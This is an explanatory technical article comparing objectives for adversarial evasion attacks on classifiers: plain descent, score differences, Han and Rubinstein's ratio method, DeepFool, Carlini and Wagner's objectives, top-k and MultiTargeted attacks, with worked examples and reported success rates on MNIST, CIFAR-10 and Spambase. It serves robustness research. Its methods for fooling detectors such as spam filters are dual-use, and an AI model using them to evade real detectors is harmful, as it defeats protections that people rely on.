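The machines that resisted plain descent were also more accurate, so their resistance didn't come from being poor classifiers. They were still vulnerable to Han and Rubinstein's ratio method, which changed every label it attacked on the MNIST machines with γ = 0.5, so plain descent had missed label changes that were possible. When plain descent did succeed on those machines, it needed an average total change of about 18, compared with about 40 at γ = 0.05, which suggests that it succeeded mainly on images already close to a boundary.

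Han and Rubinstein varied the penalty for misclassified training examples along with γ, so the table doesn't completely isolate the effect of γ. They report that the penalty had much less influence on the success rate than γ did.

### A sharp drop with two classes

The same failure occurs in two-class machines. When the attacker tried to turn a "1" into a "2", the success rate collapsed over a narrow range of γ:

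| γ | Success rate, "1" to "2" | Support vectors close to the other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90.1% | 68.4% |
| 0.11 | 68.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.125 | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The machine's ordinary accuracy was at least 99.5% in the first four rows and 98.6% in the last. The γ at which the attack's success rate drops depends on the direction of the attack. At γ = 0.05, every attack from "1" to "2" succeeded, but only 17.0% of those from "2" to "1" did. On Spambase the decline was more gradual. The success rate for disguising spam as legitimate mail fell from 41.8% at γ = 0.2 to 34.6% at γ = 20 and 13.3% at γ = 100.

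The last column of the table is a measure that Han and Rubinstein propose for predicting such failures without running an attack. It is the share of support vectors that lie within 2/√γ of a support vector of the other class. At that distance, a support vector has e⁻⁴, or about 2%, of its full influence, so the measure estimates how many support vectors are close enough to the other class for its influence to be noticeable.

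The share follows the success rate closely for "1" to "2", but less closely in other cases. For "5" to "7" at γ = 0.1, the share was 0.2%, yet 41.8% of attacks succeeded. For "1" to "0" on USPS at γ = 0.06, the share was 98.3%, but only 8.0% succeeded. Even where the share is a good predictor, it predicts vulnerability to plain descent, and the results may differ for another attack.

### Two separate causes of failure

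Han and Rubinstein explain the two-class and multiclass failures in the same way, but their explanation combines two problems. First, with any number of classes, the gradient can vanish or lead the attacker away from the boundary. Second, with three or more classes, the top score and the competing classes' scores can fall together.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose that inputs are points on a line, with one support vector for class 1 at 0 and one for class 2 at 1. Both have a weight of one, and b is zero. A two-class machine then has the score

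g(x) = exp(−γx²) − exp(−γ(x − 1)²)

which is positive to the left of 0.5, where the label is class 1, and negative to the right. The attacker starts at −0.5 and has to move right to change the label. Moving left lowers g by taking the input away from class 1's support vector, and moving right lowers it by bringing the input closer to class 2's.

At γ = 0.2, the influence of class 2 is stronger, so plain descent moves right and crosses the boundary. At γ = 1, that influence is too weak, and plain descent moves left. g falls from 0.67 to 0.02 by the time the input reaches −2, but it stays above zero however far the attacker continues. A general formula in Han and Rubinstein implies that the direction switches at γ = (ln 3)/2, or about 0.55.

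The rival's score, −g, rises throughout this failed attack. Including it in the objective wouldn't help, because with two classes, minimizing the score difference follows the same path. The two-class failures are therefore evidence against this kind of gradient search, but they don't show that the attacker should have minimized the difference instead.

Biggio and colleagues described the problem in 2013. An attacker can evade a detector by moving away from the malicious class in any direction if the boundary encloses that class. But if the boundary encloses the legitimate class instead, the same movement may end in a region without data that the detector still labels malicious. They therefore added a term to the attack's objective that draws the input towards legitimate examples. The term raised the success rate against a Gaussian-kernel detector with γ = 1 but lowered it against a linear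 detector, where gradient descent without the term already took a more direct path.

Now suppose the two classes on the line have separate scores, f₁ = exp(−γx²) and f₂ = exp(−γ(x − 1)²). Class 2's support vector no longer affects f₁, so plain descent moves left from −0.5 for any γ. At γ = 0.2, where the two-class attack succeeded, moving to −2 lowers f₁ from 0.95 to 0.45, but it also lowers f₂ from 0.64 to 0.17, so class 1 keeps the label. Real one-vs-all scorers lie between these two examples, because each subtracts the influence of the other classes' support vectors but combines all those classes into one negative group.

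Each class's score approaches its own constant b far from all the support vectors. The classifier picks the class with the largest b there, so moving a sample into that region can't change its label if the classifier already assigns it to that class.

The experiments don't show how many of the multiclass failures came from scores falling together. The two-class results show that a misdirected search can reduce success almost to zero even when scores don't fall together. The multiclass success rate at γ = 0.5 was higher, at about 24%, perhaps because any of nine wrong labels counted as a success. Small gradients don't fully explain the failures either. Han and Rubinstein set the step size by the largest change to any one feature, so a small gradient could still produce a full-sized step, and the gradient's direction may have mattered more than its length.

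### Why linear machines gave 100%

A linear score has the same nonzero gradient everywhere. With two classes, every full step of plain gradient descent therefore lowers the score by the same amount for a given step size, and the input must cross the boundary if the attacker is allowed to change it enough.

With more classes, the rivals' scores can still fall, but the attacker needs only one rival with w_top·wⱼ smaller than ‖w_top‖². The top class's lead over that rival shrinks at a constant rate until it disappears, unless another rival overtakes the top class first. Each one-vs-all scorer is trained to give low scores to the other classes' examples, so it is unlikely that all nine rivals' weights point strongly in the same direction as the top class's.

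The 30-step limit was also large enough for plain descent to succeed. The average total change was about 28 for the linear machines with a wider margin and about 18 for those with a narrower margin, whose boundaries were closer to the images. A tighter budget could make plain descent fail even on these machines, as it does in Robey and colleagues' example, where all three scores are linear.

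## The case for the difference between two scores

The label changes as soon as another class's score passes the top class's score, so an attacker can work directly on the difference between the two. In the three-class example from Robey and colleagues, plain descent uses its whole budget and leaves class 1 ahead by 0.2. With the same budget, an attacker who lowers the difference between the scores of class 1 and class 3 moves diagonally from the start and puts class 3 ahead by 0.13.

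### An objective that matches the goal

Let "top" stand for the class that leads at the start of the attack, even if it later loses the lead. Its score difference from the strongest rival is

m(x) = f_top(x) − max f_j(x)

where the maximum runs over all the rivals. The label changes once m falls below zero. With several rivals, neither the top class's raw score nor its softmax probability has a single threshold of this kind.

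Robey and colleagues prove that if the lowest value of m within the budget is below zero, the input that produces it has a new label. If the lowest value isn't below zero, no input within the budget has a new label, because a new label requires m to be below zero. An attacker who uses cross-entropy instead has no such guarantee. Robey and colleagues' proof makes no assumption about the shape of the scores, whereas a similar theorem by Gowal and colleagues covers only linear functions.

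The guarantee concerns the lowest value of m, which a gradient search may not reach. It also isn't unique to differences between raw scores. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so the difference between two probabilities has the same sign as the difference between their logits. If the scores are positive, their ratio falls below one exactly when their difference falls below zero. An attacker who could search the whole budget would therefore find a label change, if one exists, with any of these objectives. In practice, attackers follow gradients, which differ between the objectives.

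### How the gradient treats the two scores

The gradient of a score difference is the difference between two gradients:

∇(f_top − f_j) = ∇f_top − ∇f_j

Descending it combines a push that lowers the top score with a push that raises the rival's. For linear scores, one step of size η changes the gap by

−η‖w_top − w_j‖²

which is never positive. The gap therefore narrows at every step unless the two classes have identical weights. Plain descent has no such assurance.

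In the earlier two-class example, where plain descent doubled the top class's lead, the weights were (1, 0) for the top class and (2, 1) for the rival. Their difference is (−1, −1), so the attacker moves along (1, 1). The gap of 1 closes after the attacker moves 0.71, at the point (3.5, −3.5), where both classes score 3.5. The top class started at 3, so its score rose during a successful attack. The combined step always narrows the gap, but the top class's score can rise or the rival's can fall along the way.

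Features that affect both scores equally cancel out in the gradient of the difference. A handwritten "3" and an "8" share their right-hand curves, so fading those curves changes the difference little. The attacker gains more by adding ink on the left of a "3", where an "8" has strokes that a "3" lacks.

With several rivals, the attacker usually recomputes all the scores at each step and targets the rival with the highest score. In the digit recogniser, the first steps would raise the score for "8" relative to the score for "3". If "5" overtook "8", the next steps would raise the score for "5" instead. Gowal and colleagues call this version the margin loss, and distinguish it from a logit difference with one fixed rival. Because the margin loss includes only one rival at a time, two rivals can't cancel out as they do under cross-entropy in the example from Robey and colleagues. The two rivals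 tie at the start of that example, and the attacker can succeed by choosing either.

### One-vs-all scorers in a robot

Melis and colleagues used this objective to extend the two-class attack of Biggio and colleagues to the iCub's object recogniser. They define it for any chosen class k:

Ω(x) = f_k(x) − max f_l(x)

where the maximum runs over every class except k. In an untargeted attack, k is the true class and the attacker lowers Ω. In a targeted attack, k is the chosen wrong class and the attacker raises Ω. The attack takes projected gradient steps until Ω hardly changes. To get the gradient, the attacker works backwards from the scores to the deep network's features and from those to the pixels.

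The attacker can also set a lower and upper limit for each pixel, and freeze a pixel by setting both limits to its current value. Melis and colleagues used this to restrict one attack to the printed label on a detergent bottle, as if someone had put a sticker there. The altered image fooled the recogniser, although they didn't make a physical sticker.

Melis and colleagues ran their tests on photographs of 28 objects, four each of seven kinds, and on a simpler set with one object of each kind. As the L2 budget grew, one-vs-all SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels lost accuracy at similar rates. But in Han and Rubinstein's experiments, Gaussian SVMs with a high kernel precision γ resisted plain descent much better than linear ones. The two results are compatible because the iCub SVMs used different features and a γ of at most 0.01, and Melis and colleagues didn't try plain descent on them.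 Their experiment shows that attacks using the score difference work on one-vs-all classifiers, but not that they work better than attacks using the top score alone. Han and Rubinstein object to the difference and prefer a ratio.

The third classifier tested was a Gaussian machine that rejected any image for which no class scored above zero. Its accuracy declined more slowly, and rose at small budgets. Melis and colleagues suggest that small changes moved the images away from all the training data, where the machine could reject them as abnormal, and that larger changes then moved them into the region of another class.

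The score difference no longer matches the attacker's goal against such a classifier. To get a wrong label, a rival class must outscore the top class and also score above zero, but Ω includes only the first condition. An attacker could meet the second by continuing to raise the rival's score after it passes the top class's score.

### Why the strongest rival may not be the nearest

A small gap can take a large change to close if both scores respond to the input in nearly the same way. For linear scores, the most efficient change points along w_j − w_top, and each unit of L2 distance in that direction narrows the gap by ‖w_j − w_top‖. The distance to the boundary with rival j is therefore

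distance_j = (f_top − f_j) / ‖w_top − w_j‖

and the smallest change that reaches the boundary is

r_j = (f_top − f_j)(w_j − w_top) / ‖w_top − w_j‖²

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack based on this rule. The attack computes the distance to the boundary with each rival class and moves the input toward the nearest boundary.

The digit recogniser gives "3" a lead of 0.6 over "8" and 2.5 over "5". Suppose the weights of "3" and "8" are similar, so that their difference has a length of only 0.5, while the difference between the weights of "3" and "5" has a length of 5:

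| Rival | Score difference | Length of weight difference | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| "5" | 2.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

With a budget of 1, the attacker can reach "5" but not "8". An attacker who starts by moving towards the strongest rival, "8", narrows that gap from 0.6 to 0.1. If the move doesn't affect the gap with "5", "8" remains the strongest rival throughout, so the attack fails even if the attacker chooses the strongest rival again at each step. The lowest value of m within the budget is still well below zero, as the proof requires, but it lies in the direction of "5".

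For a neural network, DeepFool replaces the weights with the gradients at the current input. It estimates the distance to each boundary, moves the input to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The rival class can change between rounds. DeepFool then multiplies the total change by 1.02 to carry the input just past the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this greedy method doesn't guarantee the smallest change, because the estimates are accurate only near the current input.

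The nearest rival class can also depend on how the attacker measures distance. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can change every pixel by the same amount, so the rule divides the score gap by the sum of the absolute gradient differences instead of their L2 length. A class whose score depends slightly on many pixels then becomes easier to reach than one whose score depends strongly on a few.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, an earlier attack that takes a single step to raise the training loss. On a CIFAR-10 network, the fast gradient sign method needed an average change equal to 12% of the image's L2 length to make the network misclassify 90% of the images, while DeepFool needed 2.3%. On a 1,000-class ImageNet network, the figures were 4.7% and 0.19%. Much of DeepFool's advantage may come from taking several adjustable steps instead of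 a single fixed one.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, describes the other attack as solving a series of optimisation problems, usually with cross-entropy as the loss. Compared with this thorough search, DeepFool's nearest-boundary rule mostly saved time. The other attack's changes were only 4% to 30% larger than DeepFool's on the four networks where both ran, but it was far slower. On the same CIFAR-10 network, it took more than 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took 1.1.

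### Seven objectives compared

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested the choice of objective more directly. Their attacks are targeted and look for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen label t. The attacker minimises

‖δ‖² + c·J(x + δ)

where δ is the change to the image, J is an objective that reaches zero or less when the label becomes t, and c sets its weight against the size of the change. For the logit difference, J is

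max( max z_i − z_t, 0 )

where the inner maximum runs over every class except t. The target is fixed, and the competitor that it must overtake can change at each step. Once the target leads, J stays at zero and the attacker only tries to make the change smaller.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven objectives on 1,000 MNIST instances. They combined each with three methods of keeping pixels between 0 and 1: clipping the image after every step, clipping it inside the objective, or replacing each pixel with a smooth function that can't leave the range. For every combination, they searched for the best c in 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each. The table gives results for randomly chosen targets, with ranges across the three methods.

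| Objective | Success rate | Average L2 change in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 100% | 3.41–4.11 |
| Logit difference, smoothed | 100% | 3.43–4.14 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.47–4.20 |
| Cross-entropy for the target | 100% | 4.11–5.21 |
| Target's probability, up to 1/2 | 55–71% | 4.03–7.60 |
| Probability difference | 44–74% | 3.22–15.06 |
| Probability difference, smoothed | 44–74% | 3.47–15.84 |

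The averages in the last three rows cover only successful attacks. The 3.22 average for the probability difference comes from a setting where only 44% of attacks succeeded, probably on the easier images, so it doesn't show that this objective needs smaller changes.

Carlini and Wagner also targeted every wrong class and kept the result for the easiest one, which amounts to a thorough untargeted attack. The logit difference again always succeeded, with an average change of 1.94 to 2.18. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, with an average change of 2.31 to 2.93. The probability difference succeeded in 80% to 83% of cases. When they kept the result for the hardest class instead, the probability difference succeeded in 18% to 53% of cases, while the logit difference and cross-entropy stayed at 100%. The objectives ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST.

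The logit difference and the probability difference have the same sign for every input, so the proof by Robey and colleagues covers both, for targeted and untargeted attacks. Yet attacks using the logit difference always succeeded, while those using the probability difference often failed. An objective that matches the attacker's goal can still fail if its gradient is too small to guide the search.

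### Why the probability objectives failed

Carlini and Wagner trace the problem to the size of the gradient. Along a straight line from an original image to a successfully altered one, the target class's logit rises almost steadily, but its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. They report an average gradient of about one millionth (2⁻²⁰) around the original image and one half at the nearest successfully altered image.

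No single value of c suits both ends of that curve. At the start, c must be huge for the objective to outweigh the penalty for changing the image. Near the boundary, the same c makes that penalty negligible, so the attack takes large, wasteful steps. For the objective that raises the target's probability up to 1/2, the average c was a million. The logit difference has a steadier gradient, so one value of c can work throughout.

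Carlini and Wagner apply the same explanation to cross-entropy and call it the "worst performing objective function". Their own results don't support that description, since cross-entropy always succeeded and three other objectives didn't. The explanation doesn't fit cross-entropy either. If the target has probability p, the gradients are related by

∇p = p ∇(ln p)

When the target's probability p is one millionth, the gradient of p is a million times smaller than the gradient of ln p. Cross-entropy for the target is −ln p, so its gradient doesn't shrink like this when the target is unlikely. The small gradient explains why objectives based on p itself failed, but not why cross-entropy needed changes 21% to 27% larger than the logit difference did.

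Part of that gap may come from an error in the paper. The printed formula for the logarithm objective takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, and the printed cross-entropy formula has the wrong sign. If the intended logarithm formula was −ln(2p), it differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and should give the same results, but the cross-entropy changes were 18% to 24% larger. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using logits instead of raw probabilities, but weaker evidence for preferring the logit difference to cross-entropy.

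Small gradients are a particular problem when the attacker has to balance an objective against the size of the change. An attacker with a fixed budget and a fixed step length can follow even a very small gradient, as long as the computer doesn't round it to zero. Later attacks have rescaled the logit difference, and some recent ones use probability differences again. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a method by Ma and colleagues that uses only one of the difference's two terms for the first half of the steps.

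In Carlini and Wagner's final attack, the objective stops contributing once the target class's score leads the next highest score by κ, a margin the attacker sets. With κ at zero, the target's score barely exceeds the next highest, and a slight further change to the image may restore the old label. A larger κ makes the wrong label harder to undo, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that it also makes the altered image more likely to fool other networks.

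### Removing a class from a list

Search engines and image-labelling services often return several likely labels. A small attack may move the correct label from first place to second, where the user still sees it. In *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) found that DeepFool usually has this effect. On MNIST, it never pushed the correct label out of the top two.

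The true class drops out of a classifier's top k labels once k rivals score higher, so the difference that matters is between the true class's score and that of the k-th strongest rival. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *GSBAK*, with probabilities as the scores, for an attacker who sees the classifier's outputs but can't compute gradients.

Tursynbek and colleagues' method, kFool, pushes the image towards several boundaries at once. It finds the direction towards the boundary with each leading rival class, scales these directions to the same length and adds them. With k set to 5, it removed the true class from the top five for 99.8% of MNIST images. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its changes were about two to two and a half times as large as DeepFool's in L2 norm.

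An extension of Carlini and Wagner's attack to top-k lists found smaller changes than kFool but took longer. On ImageNet with k set to 5, its average change was 0.22% of the image's length and it took 33 seconds per image, compared with 0.43% and 0.68 seconds for kFool. Both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of the images.

### Classifiers that use output codes

Some classifiers give each class a codeword, a sequence of +1s and −1s, instead of an output of its own. The network produces one value for each position in the code, and the label is the class whose codeword has the largest dot product with those values. If o is the list of output values and c_k is the codeword for class k, the score of class k is o·c_k. The score difference becomes

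o·(c_top − c_j)

and its sign still determines whether rival j has overtaken the top class. The positions where the two codewords agree cancel out.

Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, adapted Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack to use the difference between two scores. With the longest search they tried, it succeeded on 99% of CIFAR-10 images but only 52% of MNIST images and 31% of traffic signs. They attribute its weakness to working on two scores at a time without accounting for the effect on the others. Their own attack, JMA, treats the network as linear near the current image and searches for the smallest change that puts the target ahead of every other class at once. Its best success rates were 100% on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 99% on the traffic signs.

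The number of scores may not fully explain the failures. The adapted attack used output values that had already passed through a function that flattens large values, much as softmax does. Another attack in the comparison used the values from before that function and focused on the position that agreed least with the target's codeword. It reached 99% on CIFAR-10, 73% on MNIST and 93% on the traffic signs, even though it worked on only one position at a time. Flattened outputs therefore probably caused some of the failures.

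On an ordinary traffic-sign network with one output per class, the original logit-difference attack did much better. It succeeded on 82% of images, compared with 98% for JMA, and its changes were less than a fifth as large as JMA's. Tondi and colleagues accept that focusing on the target's score is close to optimal for such networks.

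## The case for the ratio of two scores

An attacker can also measure the top class's lead by division. Han and Rubinstein proposed this as a remedy for the failures of plain descent on Gaussian-kernel SVMs. Their gradient-quotient method lowers the top class score divided by a rival's score:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − εₜ ∇( f_top(xₜ) / f_j(xₜ) )

where εₜ is the step size. In an untargeted attack, j is the strongest rival, and the attacker looks up the two highest scores again at every step. In a targeted attack, j is the chosen wrong class throughout. The aim is to lower the current class's score and raise the other one. A score difference has the same aim, but Han and Rubinstein reject it on the ground that it shares plain descent's flaws.

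### How the ratio weights the two gradients

The quotient rule gives the gradient of the ratio:

∇(f_top / f_j) = (1/f_j) (∇f_top − r ∇f_j), where r = f_top / f_j

If both scores are positive, descending the gradient of r, the top score divided by the rival's, pushes the top score down and the rival's up. The score difference does the same but weights the two scores' gradients equally, whereas the ratio multiplies the rival's gradient by r, which is above one as long as the top class leads. In the digit recogniser, where "3" scores 2.0 and "8" scores 1.4, the gradient for "8" gets a weight of 1.43. If "8" scored only 0.25, the weight would be 8. As the rival's score approaches the top score, r approaches one and the directions of the ratio's and the difference's gradients converge.

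The extra weight can reverse the direction of the attack. In the earlier example, inputs lie on a line and the separate scores are exp(−γx²) and exp(−γ(x − 1)²). Plain descent from −0.5 moves left, away from the boundary at 0.5. At γ = 1, the slopes of the two scores at the start are 0.78 and 0.32, so both scores rise towards the right. Lowering their difference also moves the attacker left, because 0.78 is larger than 0.32. But the scores are 0.78 and 0.11, so their ratio r is about 7.4. Lowering the ratio multiplies the rival's slope by r, which gives 2.34. This is larger than 0.78, so the attacker moves right.

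The ratio works from any starting point in this example and for any γ. Dividing one score by the other gives

f₁ / f₂ = exp(γ(1 − 2x))

which falls steadily as x increases. Each Gaussian score flattens out far from its support vector, but their ratio doesn't. This is the best theoretical argument for the method on Gaussian kernels, although real scorers add a constant and combine many support vectors, so their ratio is less tidy.

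For positive scores, lowering the ratio of the top score to the rival's depends on percentage changes. The ratio falls if both scores fall but the top score falls by a larger percentage, or if both rise but the rival's rises by a larger percentage. In the second case, the input can move away from the decision boundary. Suppose the input has one feature x, the top class scores 4 + x and the rival scores 2 + 0.75x. Moving from x = 0 to x = 1 lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.82 but widens the gap from 2 to 2.25. As x increases further, the ratio keeps falling towards 1.33 but never reaches one. The boundary is in the other direction, at x = −8, where both classes score −4.

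That failure depends on the boundary lying where the scores are negative. Along any straight line on which the rival's score stays positive, the ratio of two linear scores rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant. If some allowed input has a ratio below one, a step towards it lowers the ratio immediately, so the search can't stall before the label changes. This guarantee holds only if the scores are linear and the rival's score is positive throughout the budget.

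### The size of each step

Han and Rubinstein choose the step size by limiting how much the most affected feature changes. For a greyscale image, the pixel with the largest gradient component changes by between 5√t and 10√t grey levels at step t, which is 5 to 10 levels at the first step and 27 to 55 at the thirtieth. The lower limit is needed because of rounding. If the most affected pixel moved by less than five levels, most of the others would probably not move at all, and the attack would be very slow. The steps grow because the starting size is conservative and the attack has at most 30 steps.

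The rule controls the length of each step but not the total size of the attack. Thirty steps of even the smallest permitted length add up to about 560 grey levels, more than twice the full range of a pixel. The rule also cancels the length of the gradient, so only the sign of the factor 1/f_j matters. Any advantage of the ratio over plain descent must then come from the direction of its steps.

### Results against plain descent

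Han and Rubinstein trained five Gaussian machines and five linear ones on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST images. They also attacked a Gaussian machine trained on USPS and a radial-basis network, a small neural network whose 600 hidden units each respond to inputs near a particular point.

| Classifier | Plain descent | Ratio method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Gaussian machines, γ = 0.5 | 24.4%, 23.7% | 100% on all five |
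| MNIST, linear machines, wider margin | 100%, 100% | 100% on all five |
| USPS, Gaussian machine | 38.2% | 71.2% |
| MNIST, radial-basis network | 79.9% | 74.1% |

The first row is the strongest result for the ratio. Han and Rubinstein used 800 test images per machine and report that the success rate stayed at 100% for every γ they tried between 0.01 and 10. The average total change was about 18, the same as for plain descent, which changed the labels of only a quarter of the images.

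On the linear machines, where both methods always succeeded, attacking the ratio required smaller changes. For the two machines attacked by both methods, the average change fell from 28.5 to 19.3 and from 26.8 to 20.6. An attack on the score difference might reduce the changes as much, so these results support including a competing class's score in the objective, but not dividing by it.

The first version of the paper covered only MNIST. A revision of May 2017 added the USPS machine and the radial-basis network, which revealed the method's main weakness. Han and Rubinstein found in their USPS log files that the second-highest score was always negative, and it was negative on the network too. They conclude that the method works best when both scores are positive and is otherwise at least similar to plain descent, with no "obvious inferiority" in any experiment. The network is a mild exception,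 since plain descent did almost six percentage points better there.

### What negative scores do to the attack

The sign of each score changes the direction of the push, as the gradient formula shows:

| Signs | Example scores (top, rival) | Ratio | Push on top score | Push on rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 2.0, 1.4 | 1.43 | Down | Up |
| Only the rival's negative | 2.0, −0.5 | −4 | Up | Up |
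| Both negative | −0.2, −0.8 | 0.25 | Up | Down |

In the last two rows, the ratio is below one although the top class still leads, so a ratio below one doesn't show that the attack has succeeded. When both scores are negative, the rival overtakes the top class when the ratio rises above one. An attacker who lowers the ratio is then pushing the top class's score up and the rival's down, which helps the top class keep its lead.

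With only the rival's score negative, the outcome depends on which score rises faster. The attacker's step follows ∇f_top + q∇f_j, where q is the top score divided by the size of the rival's score. If the scores are linear and their weight vectors have the same length L, the gap changes in proportion to

(1 − q)(L² − w_top·w_j)

The second bracket is positive unless the weights are identical. The gap therefore narrows when q is above one, meaning that the top score is further above zero than the rival's is below it. With scores of 2.0 and −0.5, q is 4 and the gap narrows even though the attack raises the top score. With 0.3 and −0.9, q is one third and the gap widens. Cases where q is above one may explain why the ratio still beat plain descent on USPS, although Han and Rubinstein don't analyse the successful cases.

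At q = 1 the gap doesn't change. Two-class SVMs are always in this position, so the ratio method is useless against them. The method fails because one score is the negative of the other, not because there are only two classes. A two-class softmax network gives probabilities p and 1 − p, which are both positive, so lowering p/(1 − p) works as an attack.

Negative scores can make an attack fail when it would otherwise succeed. If the developer subtracts 0.9 from both scores in the example on a line, every input keeps its label and the boundary stays at 0.5. At γ = 1, the starting scores are now −0.12 and −0.79. Lowering the ratio still moves the input right, but only to 0.08, well short of the boundary. The ratio reaches a minimum there, with class 1 at 0.09 and class 2 at −0.47.

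### Aiming at a chosen digit

Han and Rubinstein met the same obstacle in targeted attacks, where they tried to turn each MNIST test image into each of the nine other digits. They used the ratio of the top score to the target digit's score. Most attempts succeeded on both the linear and the Gaussian machine, but attacks on the Gaussian machine rarely produced a "0". Han and Rubinstein attribute this to the score for "0" always being negative.

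More than half of the images that did become a "0" had started as a "6". Han and Rubinstein therefore first altered each image until the machine labelled it "6", then altered it towards "0" for up to 30 steps. The first stage always worked, and the two-stage attack doubled the overall success rate for "0". They don't explain why, but both digits have a closed loop, so an image that has become a "6" may lie closer to the support vectors for "0", where the "0" score responds more strongly to small changes.

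The detour shows that these attacks were possible but badly directed. It also weakens the case for always working on only the top class and the final target, since going through a third class can be easier.

### Attacking through another model

Han and Rubinstein also tested attacks through a substitute model, using each of their five Gaussian MNIST machines as a substitute for the other four. They made 15 changes to every image because the substitute and the real classifier may not change their labels at the same time. They counted an attack as successful if the real classifier mislabelled the image at any point.

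The ratio method needs an adjustment once the substitute changes its label, because the new class then has the highest score and the original class is usually second. If the attacker kept lowering the ratio, the image would move back toward the original class and oscillate around the boundary. The attacker therefore starts raising the ratio, which moves the image further into the new class.

Between 65.0% and 72.4% of the attacks transferred. The real classifier changed its label before the substitute did in only 7% to 11% of cases, so most of the successes came at or after the substitute's label change. Linear machines gave transfer rates of 54% to 71%. Han and Rubinstein compare these rates with about 40% in earlier work by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, but they don't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of continuing the attack past the boundary.

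Attacks using the same Gaussian substitutes also succeeded against the radial-basis network in 61.3% to 69.1% of cases. The ratio method achieved 74.1% with the network's own gradient, so access to that gradient helped surprisingly little, perhaps because the direct attack had to work with the network's negative scores.

### Where positive scores come from

Negative scores are normal for rival classes in a one-vs-all SVM. Each classifier is trained to output at most −1 on examples of other classes, and a runner-up can't have a probability above one half, so by Rifkin's argument its score should usually be negative. The USPS scores fit this pattern, but the MNIST scores were positive, except for "0". Han and Rubinstein don't explain the positive scores or the exception.

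The constant b in each scorer may explain this. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) prove in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* that if b is negative, a Gaussian SVM labels only a bounded region as positive. If b is positive, every input far enough from the support vectors gets a positive score. They note that training can produce either sign, depending on the data. A negative b for "0" and a positive b for every other digit would fit what happened on MNIST, but would be unusual when each scorer is trained on about nine negative examples for every positive one.

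Mendes Júnior and colleagues want b to be negative for every class, so that the classifier can reject inputs unlike anything it was trained on. Following this advice would also make the ratio method less reliable, but wouldn't necessarily make the classifier harder to evade by other means. The score difference method doesn't depend on the scores' signs, and Melis and colleagues used it against Gaussian machines that can give every class a negative score.

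Han and Rubinstein presented the paper at an AAAI workshop in February 2018 and planned to try their method on classifiers other than SVMs. No replication seems to have appeared since, though one could check the signs on MNIST, and no later attack appears to use the method.

Neural networks with softmax supply positive numbers automatically. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is

p_top / p_j = exp(z_top − z_j)

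so lowering it follows the same direction as lowering the logit difference. With a step-size rule that ignores the gradient's length, the two attacks are identical. The ratio of the raw logits is another matter, because logits can have either sign. In the failed CIFAR-10 attack described by Liu and colleagues, five of the ten logits were negative. The two highest were 1.44 and 1.04, but subtracting 1.2 from all ten would make the second negative without changing any probability.

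The attacker could avoid negative scores by adding the same constant c to all of them before dividing. This leaves the label unchanged, but the weight on the rival's gradient becomes (f_top + c)/(f_j + c), which approaches one as c grows. A large constant therefore turns the ratio method into an attack on the score difference, while a small one keeps the extra weight on weak rivals' gradients but may leave some scores below zero. Croce and Hein avoid choosing a constant by using an objective that divides one score difference by another.

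## The case for attacking one rival class at a time

An attack that targets the strongest rival class at every step can fail when only a different rival can overtake the top class within the allowed perturbation. Gowal and colleagues therefore propose MultiTargeted, which attacks each rival separately. It runs PGD from several random starting points, assigns one rival j to each run, and lowers f_top − f_j throughout that run. The attack is still untargeted, since any run that changes the label counts as a success.

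### A dead end with three classes

Their example has one feature, x, and three linear scores. Suppose the attacker can set x anywhere between −1 and 1. The true class leads class 1 by 0.4 − 0.3x and class 2 by 0.4 + 0.6x, so both leads are 0.4 at x = 0. Increasing x reduces the lead over class 1, but only to 0.1 at x = 1. Decreasing x allows class 2 to overtake the true class, and at x = −1 class 2 leads by 0.2.

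If the random start is to the right of zero, class 1 is the strongest rival, so the attacker moves right and gets stuck at x = 1 with the label unchanged. More steps don't help, because any step back towards class 2 widens the top class's lead over class 1. A start to the left of zero succeeds. Two random starts therefore both fail a quarter of the time, so the success rate is 75%. MultiTargeted assigns one of its two starts to class 2. That run moves left wherever it begins, so the attack always succeeds.

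In a more extreme version, class 2 is the strongest rival only near the far end of the range. At least one of two random starts then succeeds just 25% of the time, so each has about a 13% chance. Ten starts would all fail in almost a quarter of cases.

To see how often this happens, Gowal and colleagues generated a million linear classifiers with one feature and three classes, drawing the weights and constants at random between −1 and 1. Among the cases where a label change was possible, an attack that pursued the strongest rival from two random starts succeeded 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both rivals were within reach, but only 92.39% of the time when only one was. About half of the attackable cases therefore had only one reachable rival. With more classes, the attack also worked less well when fewer rivals were within reach. Gowal and colleagues expect good classifiers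 to have few reachable rivals, so the attack could fail more often on those classifiers, where a reliable test matters most.

### Why separate runs work on linear classifiers

The top class's lead over its strongest rival is the smallest of its leads over all the rivals. If the scores are linear, each lead has the same gradient everywhere. An attacker who lowers one lead by gradient steps therefore reaches that lead's lowest value within the budget from any starting point, provided the budget is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. L1, L2 and L∞ budgets are all convex.

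The smallest of several linear functions doesn't have this property. It can have several low points, which in the example are x = 1 and x = −1, and a gradient search may stop at either. An attacker using cross-entropy on a linear classifier can get stuck in the same way.

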